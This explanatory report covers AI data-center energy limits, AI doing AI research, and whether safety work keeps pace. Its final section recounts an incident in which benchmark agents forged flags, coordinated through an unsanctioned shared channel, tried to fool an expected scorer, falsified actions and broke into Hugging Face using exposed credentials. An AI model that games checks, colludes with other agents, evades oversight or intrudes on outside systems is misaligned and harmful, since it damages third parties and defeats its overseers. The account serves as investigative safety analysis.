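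Total demand rises anyway, because people use AI more and ask it to do bigger jobs. Generating video, reasoning at length or working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) puts the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours, so someone who sends 100 such prompts a day uses 24 watt-hours. Suppose a year later each prompt takes a tenth of the energy, but one of the 100 is now an agent's task that takes 1,000 times as much as each of the others. The 99 prompts use about 2.4 watt-hours and the agent's task uses 24, so the total rises slightly, to about 26.4.

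Efficiency gains are also unlikely to save electricity while customers want more computing than developers can supply. A developer whose software becomes twice as efficient uses the freed chips to serve more customers or run more experiments, rather than switching them off. Efficiency would reduce electricity use only if demand for AI stopped growing faster than efficiency improved.

### Waiting for a connection

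A data center can open within two to three years, but power plants and transmission lines usually take longer to build, as the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* pointed out in 2025. Before a utility connects a large customer, it has to check whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load when demand is highest. If they cannot, the customer has to wait for new ones to be built.

Connection queues also contain many projects that will fail. In Britain, 140 proposed data centers could together require 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology. Nobody expects all of them to be built, but grid planners cannot easily tell which applicants are serious.

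Equipment is scarce too. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) plots bottlenecks on a scale of up to six years. They include gas turbines, grid connections, new transmission lines, and transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and the site. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. Some newer power electronics for AI racks depend on materials from a few producers, notably in China.

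### Ways round the queue

The most popular way to avoid waiting for a grid connection is to burn gas on site. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that developers of the largest proposed campuses plan to build and run their own off-grid power plants. In June, the IEA counted 47 GW of on-site gas projects for US data centers. *How AI is powered* (2026), by the campaign group Better Data Center Project, counts 177 GW of planned capacity.

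Most of this planned on-site capacity may never operate. The IEA's satellite tracking showed land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the US projects, and the agency expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site capacity worldwide by 2030. A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators for when turbines break down or need maintenance. The IEA estimates that on-site plants must have 30% to 70% more capacity than the data center needs, so a 1 GW data center would require 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, which would worsen the turbine shortage.

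Developers accept this because electricity is a small part of their costs. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 1 GW of constant power costs about $700 million a year, or $3.5 billion over five years. Even if on-site power cost twice as much as the grid, the extra $3.5 billion would be small compared with the cost of leaving up to $50 billion of chips and buildings idle for a year.

Batteries can smooth sudden swings in an AI data center's power use. Thousands of chips working on one training run start and stop together, so the load can swing by more than half the site's rated capacity within a second. Gas turbines can't easily follow such swings, but batteries respond almost at once. The IEA expects data centers to install 20 to 25 GW of battery storage by 2030. *Colossus 2 набирает мощность* (Jin, 2026) reports that Colossus 2 will get Tesla batteries that hold 3.3 gigawatt-hours. That could run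 946 MW of equipment for about three and a half hours, or barely 80 minutes if the site reaches the size Musk predicts. Such batteries can cover a short outage or an evening peak, but power plants still have to generate the electricity they store.

A data center can get onto the grid sooner with a flexible connection, which requires it to use less power when supply is short. Since utilities build for the few hours of highest demand, a customer that can avoid those hours may not require new plants or lines. To cut back, the site can run on batteries, pause a training run or send customers' requests to other data centers. Frequent cutbacks leave expensive chips unused for longer, so the arrangement suits grids that are short of power only occasionally.

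Developers can also divide a training run among several sites, each working on part of the data and exchanging results with the others. Google DeepMind has trained models this way. No single grid then has to supply the whole run, but the run uses at least as much energy in total, and the sites need very fast connections. Training, experiments and serving customers each used about a third of AI power in 2025. Customer requests are easier to spread across sites than training because they do not depend on one another.

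Nuclear power could help in the longer term. Data center operators have conditional agreements to buy power from 45 GW of small modular reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024. Those reactors may open in the 2030s, which is too late for a developer short of electricity in 2027.

### Carbon and water

To environmental researchers, "sustainable AI" usually means AI that either has a small environmental footprint or helps other industries reduce theirs. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the energy the world consumes. That is more than three times the electricity data centers are likely to use in 2030, but the savings depend on companies adopting these uses widely. Neither kind of sustainability has much to do with whether AI develops too fast, since a developer could train a dangerous model entirely on solar power.

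The *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects that data centers' carbon dioxide emissions will rise 70% by 2030. Since their electricity use doubles, emissions per unit of electricity would fall about 15%. Emissions depend heavily on location. By 2030, gas is likely to supply around 60% of the electricity for US data centers and coal nearly half the electricity for Chinese AI data centers, while renewables supply about 70% in the European Union. In April the IEA projected that data centers would emit about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 2% of emissions from electricity generation worldwide.

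If gas plants that emit 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour supplied all 7.1 TWh in the Colossus 2 example, the site would emit about 2.8 million tonnes a year. Better Data Center Project estimates that all of Anthropic's computing could emit 32 million tonnes in 2028. That estimate comes from critics of the industry and depends on Anthropic's compute commitments turning into working data centers, but it is plausible when compared with the IEA's total.

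Google reports that its median text prompt emits 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and uses 0.26 milliliters of water, about five drops. These figures don't cover agents' tasks. The carbon figure is also reduced to account for Google's purchases of clean energy. At the average carbon intensity of the US grid, generating the same electricity would emit nearly three times as much.

Data centers often cool themselves by evaporating water, and many power plants do too, so a data center's direct water use is only part of its total. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers consumed about 66 billion liters directly in 2023, and nearly 800 billion liters through the electricity they used. A site can save water by cooling with air or chillers instead, but this usually takes more electricity, so some of the water use moves to the power plant.

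National totals are also a poor guide to whether a town will run short of water. Google reported that its data center complex in Council Bluffs, Iowa, consumed about a billion gallons (3.8 billion liters) in 2024. That amount may be manageable beside the Missouri River but a serious problem in a desert.

### The vote against data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments.

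Ohio had 21 of the data center measures. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio communities banned data centers outright. Four more banned those using over 25 MW; Colossus 2 uses almost 40 times that much. A Wisconsin measure requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Some of the other votes, including several in Illinois, were only advisory.

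These towns are not a random sample, since measures usually reach the ballot where people already object to something, but national surveys point the same way. AIAIAI.FYI cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of US adults opposed AI data centers in their area. It also cites Pew surveys in which the share calling data centers mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in the summer. Building in the countryside may not avoid this opposition. Of 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people.

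Opponents of data centers object to noise, water use, pollution and the loss of land, and they frequently cite higher electricity bills. A new data center does not always raise bills. For example, a utility with fixed costs of $1 billion a year that sells 10 TWh a year has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. If a data center buys another 2 TWh and the utility has capacity to spare, it can spread the same costs over 12 TWh and charge 8.3 cents. If the utility has to spend another $400 million a year on plants and lines, the charge rises to 11.7 cents for all customers.

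The IEA's comparison of electricity prices between 2019 and 2024 found that growing demand did not necessarily raise prices. But data centers are riskier customers than most because they arrive quickly and often ask for larger connections than they need at first. A utility may build for demand that comes late or never, and other customers could end up paying. Regulators can reduce this risk by requiring data centers to pay for the equipment built for them, whether or not they use it.

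In January 2026, Microsoft promised to cover the full cost of powering its data centers, replenish more water than they use and stop seeking local property tax breaks. The next month, Anthropic promised to pay for the grid upgrades its sites require and to cover any price increases they cause for other customers. Such promises could settle the dispute over electricity bills if regulators enforce them, but they don't address noise or exhaust from gas turbines. Public opinion of data centers became more negative in the months after these promises.

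State governments could do much more than towns to slow data center construction. During her campaign, Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, an exemption that researchers project will cost $3.3 billion. New York's governor issued an order on very large data centers in July, but AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers* reports that the state has not decided whether the order covers a disputed 500 MW project.

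### Will energy stop AI, slow it or move it?

Energy is unlikely to stop AI development. The IEA projects that even in 2030, AI-focused data centers will use under 2% of the world's electricity, and developers can pay more for power than almost any other industry.

A slowdown is more likely. Tripling the electricity use of AI-focused sites in five years means growth of about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. If chips also become 40% more efficient each year, computing could grow 1.75-fold annually (1.25 × 1.4). Growth may be faster, because the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025 while AI-focused sites used only 50% more electricity, which means each unit of electricity supported about twice as much computing. If that doubling continued every year, compute could grow 2.5-fold annually, the same as recent chip sales. But the 2025 comparison is probably too optimistic, because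 many of the chips counted at the end of the year had run for only part of it.

The IEA's forecast could also be too low. Epoch AI considers more than 100 GW of AI capacity plausible by 2030. Running constantly, that 100 GW would use 876 TWh a year, almost twice the IEA's figure for AI-focused sites. Which forecast proves closer depends largely on how many of the planned gas plants and grid connections are completed on time.

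As with chips, an electricity shortage would probably affect frontier AI development last, because the largest developers can outbid smaller customers for data centers that already have power.

Local opposition has so far moved projects more than it has prevented them. AIAIAI.FYI's map shows 76 large AI sites operating, 20 under construction and eight contested, blocked or cancelled, though the last group comes from a separate, hand-checked list that may miss some. Most projects that move will probably stay within North America, which had 80% of the power planned for giant data centers in 2025 proposals. A developer turned away by one Ohio town can try another county, but a statewide moratorium in Texas would be harder to avoid because finding a site in another state and waiting for a new grid connection could take years.

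## AI that does AI research

Chips, money and electricity limit how much compute developers have. Their progress with that compute depends on research, and AI models now do a growing share of that research. By September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code, and AI's help probably explains much of the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. Research could then accelerate further, because faster research produces models that are better at research.

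### How the loop works

Suppose a researcher suspects that a change to the training procedure would let a model learn more from the same data. Someone has to write the code, try the change on small models, fix whatever breaks and work out what the results mean. If the idea looks good after that, it goes into the next large training run. In 2022 people did nearly all of this work. Now an AI agent can do much of it while the researcher supervises several other agents. The researcher tests more ideas and finds more that work, so the next model is better than it would otherwise have been. That model is also better at helping with research, so the next round goes faster.

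*When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 report in which Anthropic asked for an option to slow down, gives an example from the company's own work. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

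In the weak form of this recursion, people still choose the goals and judge the results, and AI speeds up the work in between. In the strong form, an AI system designs and trains its successor without people. Anthropic says the strong form has not arrived and is not inevitable. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, instead distinguishes an "easy" version, in which AI replaces the people who develop AI, from a "hard" version, in which an AI redesigns itself while keeping its memories and goals.

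Development could speed up a great deal without the hard version. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball expects the effective workforces of frontier companies to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within one or two years, mostly through AI agents.

### An equation for the pace

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes the pace of AI development as

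dF/dt = φ(F) (xK)^ε

- *F* is the capability of the best model. It runs from 0, for AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, for AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all mental work. The pace, dF/dt, is how much *F* rises per month.
- *K* is the developer's total compute and *x* is the share that goes to capability research, so *xK* is the compute behind that research.
- ε measures how strongly research speed responds to compute. If ε is 1/2, quadrupling the compute doubles the speed.
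- φ(*F*) is how productive research is when a model of capability *F* helps with it.

The loop is in φ. Capability raises φ, a higher φ raises the pace, and a faster pace raises capability sooner.

Gan works through a scenario in which the climb from 0 to 1 takes 18 months. Meanwhile, φ rises tenfold, ε is 1/2, and half of all compute goes to capability research throughout. Compute doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold. The final pace is therefore 10 × √8, or about 28, times the starting pace. The upper half of the climb takes only the last three months.

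If the pace never rose above its starting value, the same climb would take about 81 months. Gan does not give this figure, but it follows from his parameters. Because the models get better at research as they go, the climb takes only 39% as much time at constant compute as it would without their help: (1 − 1/10) ÷ ln 10 = 0.391. Because compute keeps growing, 18 months of research are worth 31.65 months at the starting level: (√8 − 1) ÷ (ln 2 ÷ 12) = 31.65. The starting pace is then

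0.391 ÷ 31.65 ≈ 0.0123 per month

and 1 ÷ 0.0123 is about 81 months. The same method separates the two causes of the acceleration.

| What improves during the climb | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so the pace stays constant | 81 months |
| Only the models' help with research | 32 months |
| Only compute | 30 months |
| Both | 18 months |

Compute would probably grow anyway, so the loop itself would shorten the climb from 30 months to 18. A chip shortage that slowed compute growth from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold, the recent growth rate of chip sales, would lengthen the climb only to about 21 months. The assumed improvement in φ matters more. If it were twofold instead of tenfold, the climb would take about 26 months.

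Holding the pace constant would also be hard, because if ε is 1/2, a developer would have to cut its research compute a hundredfold to cancel out a tenfold gain in φ.

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. Gan chose the tenfold gain as an example in a study of risk. The AI Futures Project uses the 18 months in a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, and says it is highly uncertain how fast this period would go.

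### How much of the research AI does

Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic added to its systems. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. The figure of over 90% for September comes from a securities filing, which Infobae reported in October in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*

Code is only part of research, so Anthropic built a broader measure. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced the results in September, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow types. Claude then researched how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude rated AI's part in it on Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no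 AI) to 5 (full automation). At level 4, AI "leads," meaning Claude takes a high-level request and does most of the task, and a person approves the result.

By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026. The share was 1% in March, 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June and 22% in July, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work in August, but fully automated none of it.

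Having Claude grade Claude is a weakness, though Anthropic checked the grades against employees' ratings. They matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time, while two employees rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. Nearly all the work is now rated "collaborates" or "leads," so one-level disagreements could change the 26% substantially. The rise since March is better evidence than the 26% itself, provided the raters made similar errors each month.

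Epoch AI mapped the work at frontier companies as 62 tasks and gave each a best-guess rating. According to Globaia's summary, AI already leads in writing and reviewing code, generating training data and launching training runs. People still choose what to work on, divide up the compute and decide what to release, using AI only to help them think.

OpenAI describes a similar division of labor. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern," which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

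### From more code to faster progress

AI could do a large share of the work without speeding up progress nearly as much. Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the October filing put the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. That is more than a fivefold increase in one quarter, and research can hardly have sped up that much. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure overstates productivity, and some of the extra code goes into jobs that staff would previously have skipped.

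Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the eightfold figure is still informative. If a researcher spends half the day coding, and each piece of research needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, then even instant coding would let the researcher do only twice as much research, which would need twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code suggests that extra code can replace some of the other work. On standard economic assumptions, Kwa concludes that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as valuable as it was before 2025, which is doubtful, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

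Surveys of researchers don't settle how much AI speeds up their work. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that AI had made them about four times as productive. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because few people took part and partly because people judge their own speed-up badly. Technical workers in METR's own survey said that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's employees gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew how often people had overestimated in earlier studies.

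METR timed software developers working with and without AI. Among 47 newly recruited developers, the times differed by about 4%, which is too little to distinguish from zero. But the experiment tended to miss the developers and tasks that AI would help most, so METR thinks the true effect could be much larger.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 avoids some of these problems because it starts from the models' scores instead of people's impressions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

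From March 2024 to October 2025, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since then, they have gained about 29 points a year, including unreleased models. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable analyses, and is 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The 1.4 figure would be more accurate if Anthropic trailed the frontier in 2025 and then caught up, but too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these tests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may not extend to messier work.

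METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. From this, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI's contribution by itself is a speed-up of about 1.7 times (roughly 2 to the power of 0.8). Nearly all of that comes from AI assisting people. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they see only "signs of life" of AI making major contributions to model training on its own.

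METR gave the public a clearer picture of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

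An acceleration doesn't prove that AI caused it, because a good new training method can also raise the pace. Epoch AI dates the earlier speed-up, which came with reasoning models, to April 2024, before AI did much of the research. METR's 80% is a judgment about how much of the latest change has a different cause, and outsiders can't check it because of Anthropic's redactions.

### The compute bottleneck

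The strongest reason to doubt that the loop will keep speeding up is that research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. Suppose a researcher takes a week to prepare an experiment and then runs it for a week on 1,000 chips. If AI cuts the preparation to an hour, the cycle shrinks from two weeks to about one, and speeding up the preparation further saves almost nothing. If other researchers were already using the chips during the preparation week, the company can't run any more experiments than before. AI agents also need compute, so running more of them can leave less for experiments.

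AI can reduce this problem by getting more out of each chip. Anthropic gives every new model the same test of speeding up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Engineers have already worked hard on the code for large training runs, so the gains there would probably be smaller. Agents can also catch a bug before it ruins an expensive run, or stop a failing run early.

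Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how much researchers disagree about the importance of labor. The estimates below differ eightfold on how much faster everyone at an AI company would have to work, with the same chips, to double the overall pace of progress. The last column assumes that progress rises as a fixed power of labor speed.

| Estimate | Labor speed-up needed to double progress | Progress if labor is four times as fast |
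|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5-fold | 1.8-fold |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Anthropic, as Redwood Research interprets it | 40-fold | 1.3-fold |

METR's later findings fit the first two estimates better. If the 40-fold estimate were right, Anthropic's staff would have to work about 17 times faster to produce a 1.7-fold gain from AI. Under the other estimates, they would have to work three to five times faster, which is close to what they reported in March.

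METR saw no clear bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms over the next 12 months. It also said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment, and that it might be missing some. The objection will become stronger later in the decade if growth in the leading developers' compute slows to the growth rate of the chip supply.

### Judgment and harder problems

Judgment could become the limit instead. Anthropic acknowledges large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals, in both engineering and research. To measure one part of this, it collected 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher took a wrong turn. It showed each model only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's choice or the researcher's was better. Anthropic's best model beat the researcher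 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

The improvement is real, but the test sets a low bar because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the person had room to do better. The test also covers only small decisions within a project, and people still decide which projects to start.

Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if AI never acquired good judgment, because each person could direct far more work, but this is true only up to a point. If judgment takes 10% of a researcher's time and AI does the other 90% instantly, the researcher becomes ten times as productive and then stays there. Any task that only people can do leads to a jump in speed followed by a new constant pace. Review could become such a task, as Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as quickly as Claude writes it. An automated Claude reviewer now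 also reads proposed changes.

Research also gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. In Gan's equation, φ reflects both this difficulty and the help from better models, so it rises only if the help outweighs the difficulty. The history of the Epoch Capabilities Index suggests that for a while it did not. Training compute grew about fivefold a year, which would have more than doubled the pace annually if ε were 1/2 and φ were constant. But the index rose at a nearly constant rate between late 2024 and mid-2026, so on that scale φ must have been falling about as fast as extra compute raised the pace. The comparison is rough, since the index is not Gan's *F* and training compute is only part of research compute. The numbers from Anthropic suggest that AI's help has recently begun to outweigh the growing difficulty.

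### A jump or a loop

METR's finding is compatible with either a single jump to a faster pace or a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. Globaia reports that if the current pace holds, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate. If progress keeps accelerating, the AI Futures Project's model projects four to five years' worth.

On November 10, 2026, that group's six forecasters updated their predictions in light of METR's report. All of them now expect that, if nobody deliberately slows down, an AI in 2027 will match the best human researchers' judgment and be able to do all their coding. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had put the chance of a pace as fast as the one METR found below 4%. The newsletter Scheme, however, suggested that one unusually large training run might explain the jump. If the true speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times, its writers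 would expect superintelligence around 2030 rather than 2027.

The best test for a feedback loop is whether the pace of progress keeps rising while research compute grows no faster than before. On Anthropic's version of the index, a one-time jump in pace would mean a gain of about 29 points over the next year. Four or five years of progress at the old rate of about 15 points a year would be 60 to 75 points. If the yearly gain fell back toward 15, the acceleration was temporary. Anyone making this comparison would need to know how much compute went to research, or they could mistake the effect of extra chips for a feedback loop.

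If a developer speeds up by adding agents without adding chips, compute is a weaker bottleneck than critics think. The critics are right if its pace depends on the chips, regardless of the number of agents. On the objection about judgment, the evidence would be AI taking over the choice of research directions, which Epoch AI currently puts near the bottom of its scale.

Results from a second company would help rule out the possibility that Anthropic was only catching up. In November, OpenAI published a follow-up to its September report, covering its researchers' use of agents, the experiments they run and its own version of the capabilities index.

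The public index may also have begun to rise faster. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, according to Globaia, compared with about 168 if the earlier trend of 14 points a year had continued. The gap is not much larger than the uncertainty in a single model's score, and Epoch AI recalculates older scores as it adds new models, so it will take several more releases to tell whether the trend has changed.

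## Whether safety work keeps up

When capability research doubles in speed, safety researchers have half as long to prepare for each new level of capability. They also have better models to study and AI to help them, so they may speed up too. By December 2026, they were making quick progress on failures they could measure, but the strongest models were becoming harder to oversee.

### What has to be ready, and when

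Before a developer builds or uses a stronger model, safety researchers need to have training methods that produce the intended behavior and tests that show whether the training worked. They also need containment and monitoring that limit the harm if the training and the tests both fail.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, assigns safeguards to stages of a model's life. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, computing environments closed off from the outside. When staff start using a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. Releasing the model to customers requires further protection, because misuse and misalignment could then occur on a large scale.

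The stages before a model's release now matter more, because companies first use new models for their own research. A dangerous model could do harm without ever going on sale. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI evaluate these risks before it begins broad internal use. Amodei wants outside evaluators to assess the training process as well as the finished model.

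### Why the output is hard to measure

Capability researchers can point to a higher score, while safety researchers often have to show that something won't happen. A developer that runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 (3 divided by the number of tests). If the model then does a million tasks a day, that still allows up to about 1,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both, which is doubtful if the model can recognize a test.

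Tests also become less useful as models improve. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's next report, says that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low," but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests no longer separated strong models from weaker ones.

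Safety research can be hard to tell apart from capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but can less easily see the purpose of the research. Some work serves both purposes, such as a method that makes a model safer and easier to sell by making it follow instructions more reliably. A company could therefore raise its reported safety spending just by relabeling projects.

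Trade secrets are another obstacle. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence about Anthropic's research speed to remove information that could accelerate other developers. Companies have a stronger reason to keep a measurement private when it reveals more about how they make progress.

### Compute, money and people

In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

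Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is the best recent figure, and it is far below a third. AI-driven research and development used about 12%. Anthropic published these estimates to give outsiders a view of its work and plans to have embedded evaluators monitor such figures.

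The 6% figure covers a single week, so one large experiment could have shifted it. It also counts only compute, while Bengio and his colleagues were writing about budgets. Safety researchers may use fewer chips per person than people who train large models, which would make safety's share of the budget higher than 6%. But that share would have to be more than five times as high to reach a third. People still make a version of this demand when they propose requiring a minimum share of compute for safety research.

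Even a small share of compute spending can be a lot of money for safety work. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Gan reports that, according to one frontier developer's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If 73% of Anthropic's spending went to research, a 6% share of that for safety would be about $440 million a quarter. If that share stayed constant, spending on safety compute would quadruple every year along with the rest.

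OpenAI's pledge was smaller than it sounds, because it covered only the compute the company had in 2023. If OpenAI's compute has tripled every year since, the company had 27 times as much by 2026, and the pledged amount would be about 0.7% of its 2026 total.

OpenAI now also uses compute to monitor its models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that a new monitoring system covers only the riskiest work and adds about a fifth to the compute that work uses. This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 6%, because running a monitor is different from inventing a better one.

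Counts of people and papers are less reliable. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated the number of full-time staff in the field, but the estimate relied on a guess about what fraction of people at broader organizations worked on AI safety. A reader pointed out that its list of non-technical organizations included Google DeepMind but left out Anthropic and OpenAI, which also have non-technical safety teams. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to classify publications by title. It used blog posts for OpenAI and Anthropic but a paper index for Google DeepMind, and companies choose what to put on their blogs partly for publicity. Titles also don't show how many people or chips a project needed.

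The Future of Life Institute's index gives a rough comparison between companies. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. The "existential safety" grade covers each company's strategy for preventing the worst outcomes, its internal monitoring, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers.

| Company | Overall | Existential safety | What the index notes |
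|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | Commitments to outside audits |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | Strong external testing |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | Framework now covers misalignment and internal use |
| Meta | D+ | F | More detail on how it identifies risks |
| Z.ai | D- | F | Some safety research built into products |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | More open about misalignment than other Chinese developers |
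| xAI | F | F | No evidence of a meaningful safety team |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No published safety framework |
| Mistral | F | F | Leaders play down frontier risk |

In the Future of Life Institute's ratings, existential safety was the weakest area across the industry, including at the companies that disclose the most. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, and a company that publishes little will score badly even if it does good work in private.

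Extra money would not remove every delay. On May 5, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its "moonshot" safety research from May 15 to September 30 to free resources for more general safety improvements, which it argued would do more for safety. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, by which time powerful AI might already exist.

### The Hugging Face incident

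In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each AI agent had to break into a practice target through a particular software flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. Some of their tasks were impossible because the flaw did not allow a break-in.

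OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, reconstruct what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared system for installing software. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there over five days. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others gave up their own chance of success to run risky experiments for the group.

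Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they expected the scoring program to read the record of their actions and reject any flag they had obtained improperly, so they spent days trying to fool this check. They targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find details of the scoring there. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, hundreds of agents switched to the attack and were soon running their own code on the company's servers.

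About 700 agents took part in the attack. They wrote in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the group cheat and because they tended to help other agents. Many of their runs ended early on July 12, and Hugging Face says it cut off their access on July 13. OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to fool.

The incident shows that OpenAI's ability to run agents had outgrown its ability to contain and understand them. The agents broke out of their isolation, and according to OpenAI, agents had already been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The investigators had six days at OpenAI to study the attack and about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, more than 70 per person per day, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts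 contained falsified actions. The ones the investigators saw were all small tests, but they could have missed more sophisticated ones.

The incident is weaker evidence about how AI behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, some of the tasks were broken, and the main model was an unusually persistent internal model. The agents said they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and the investigators found no reasoning about using the falsified records to deceive people. The investigators did not examine how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

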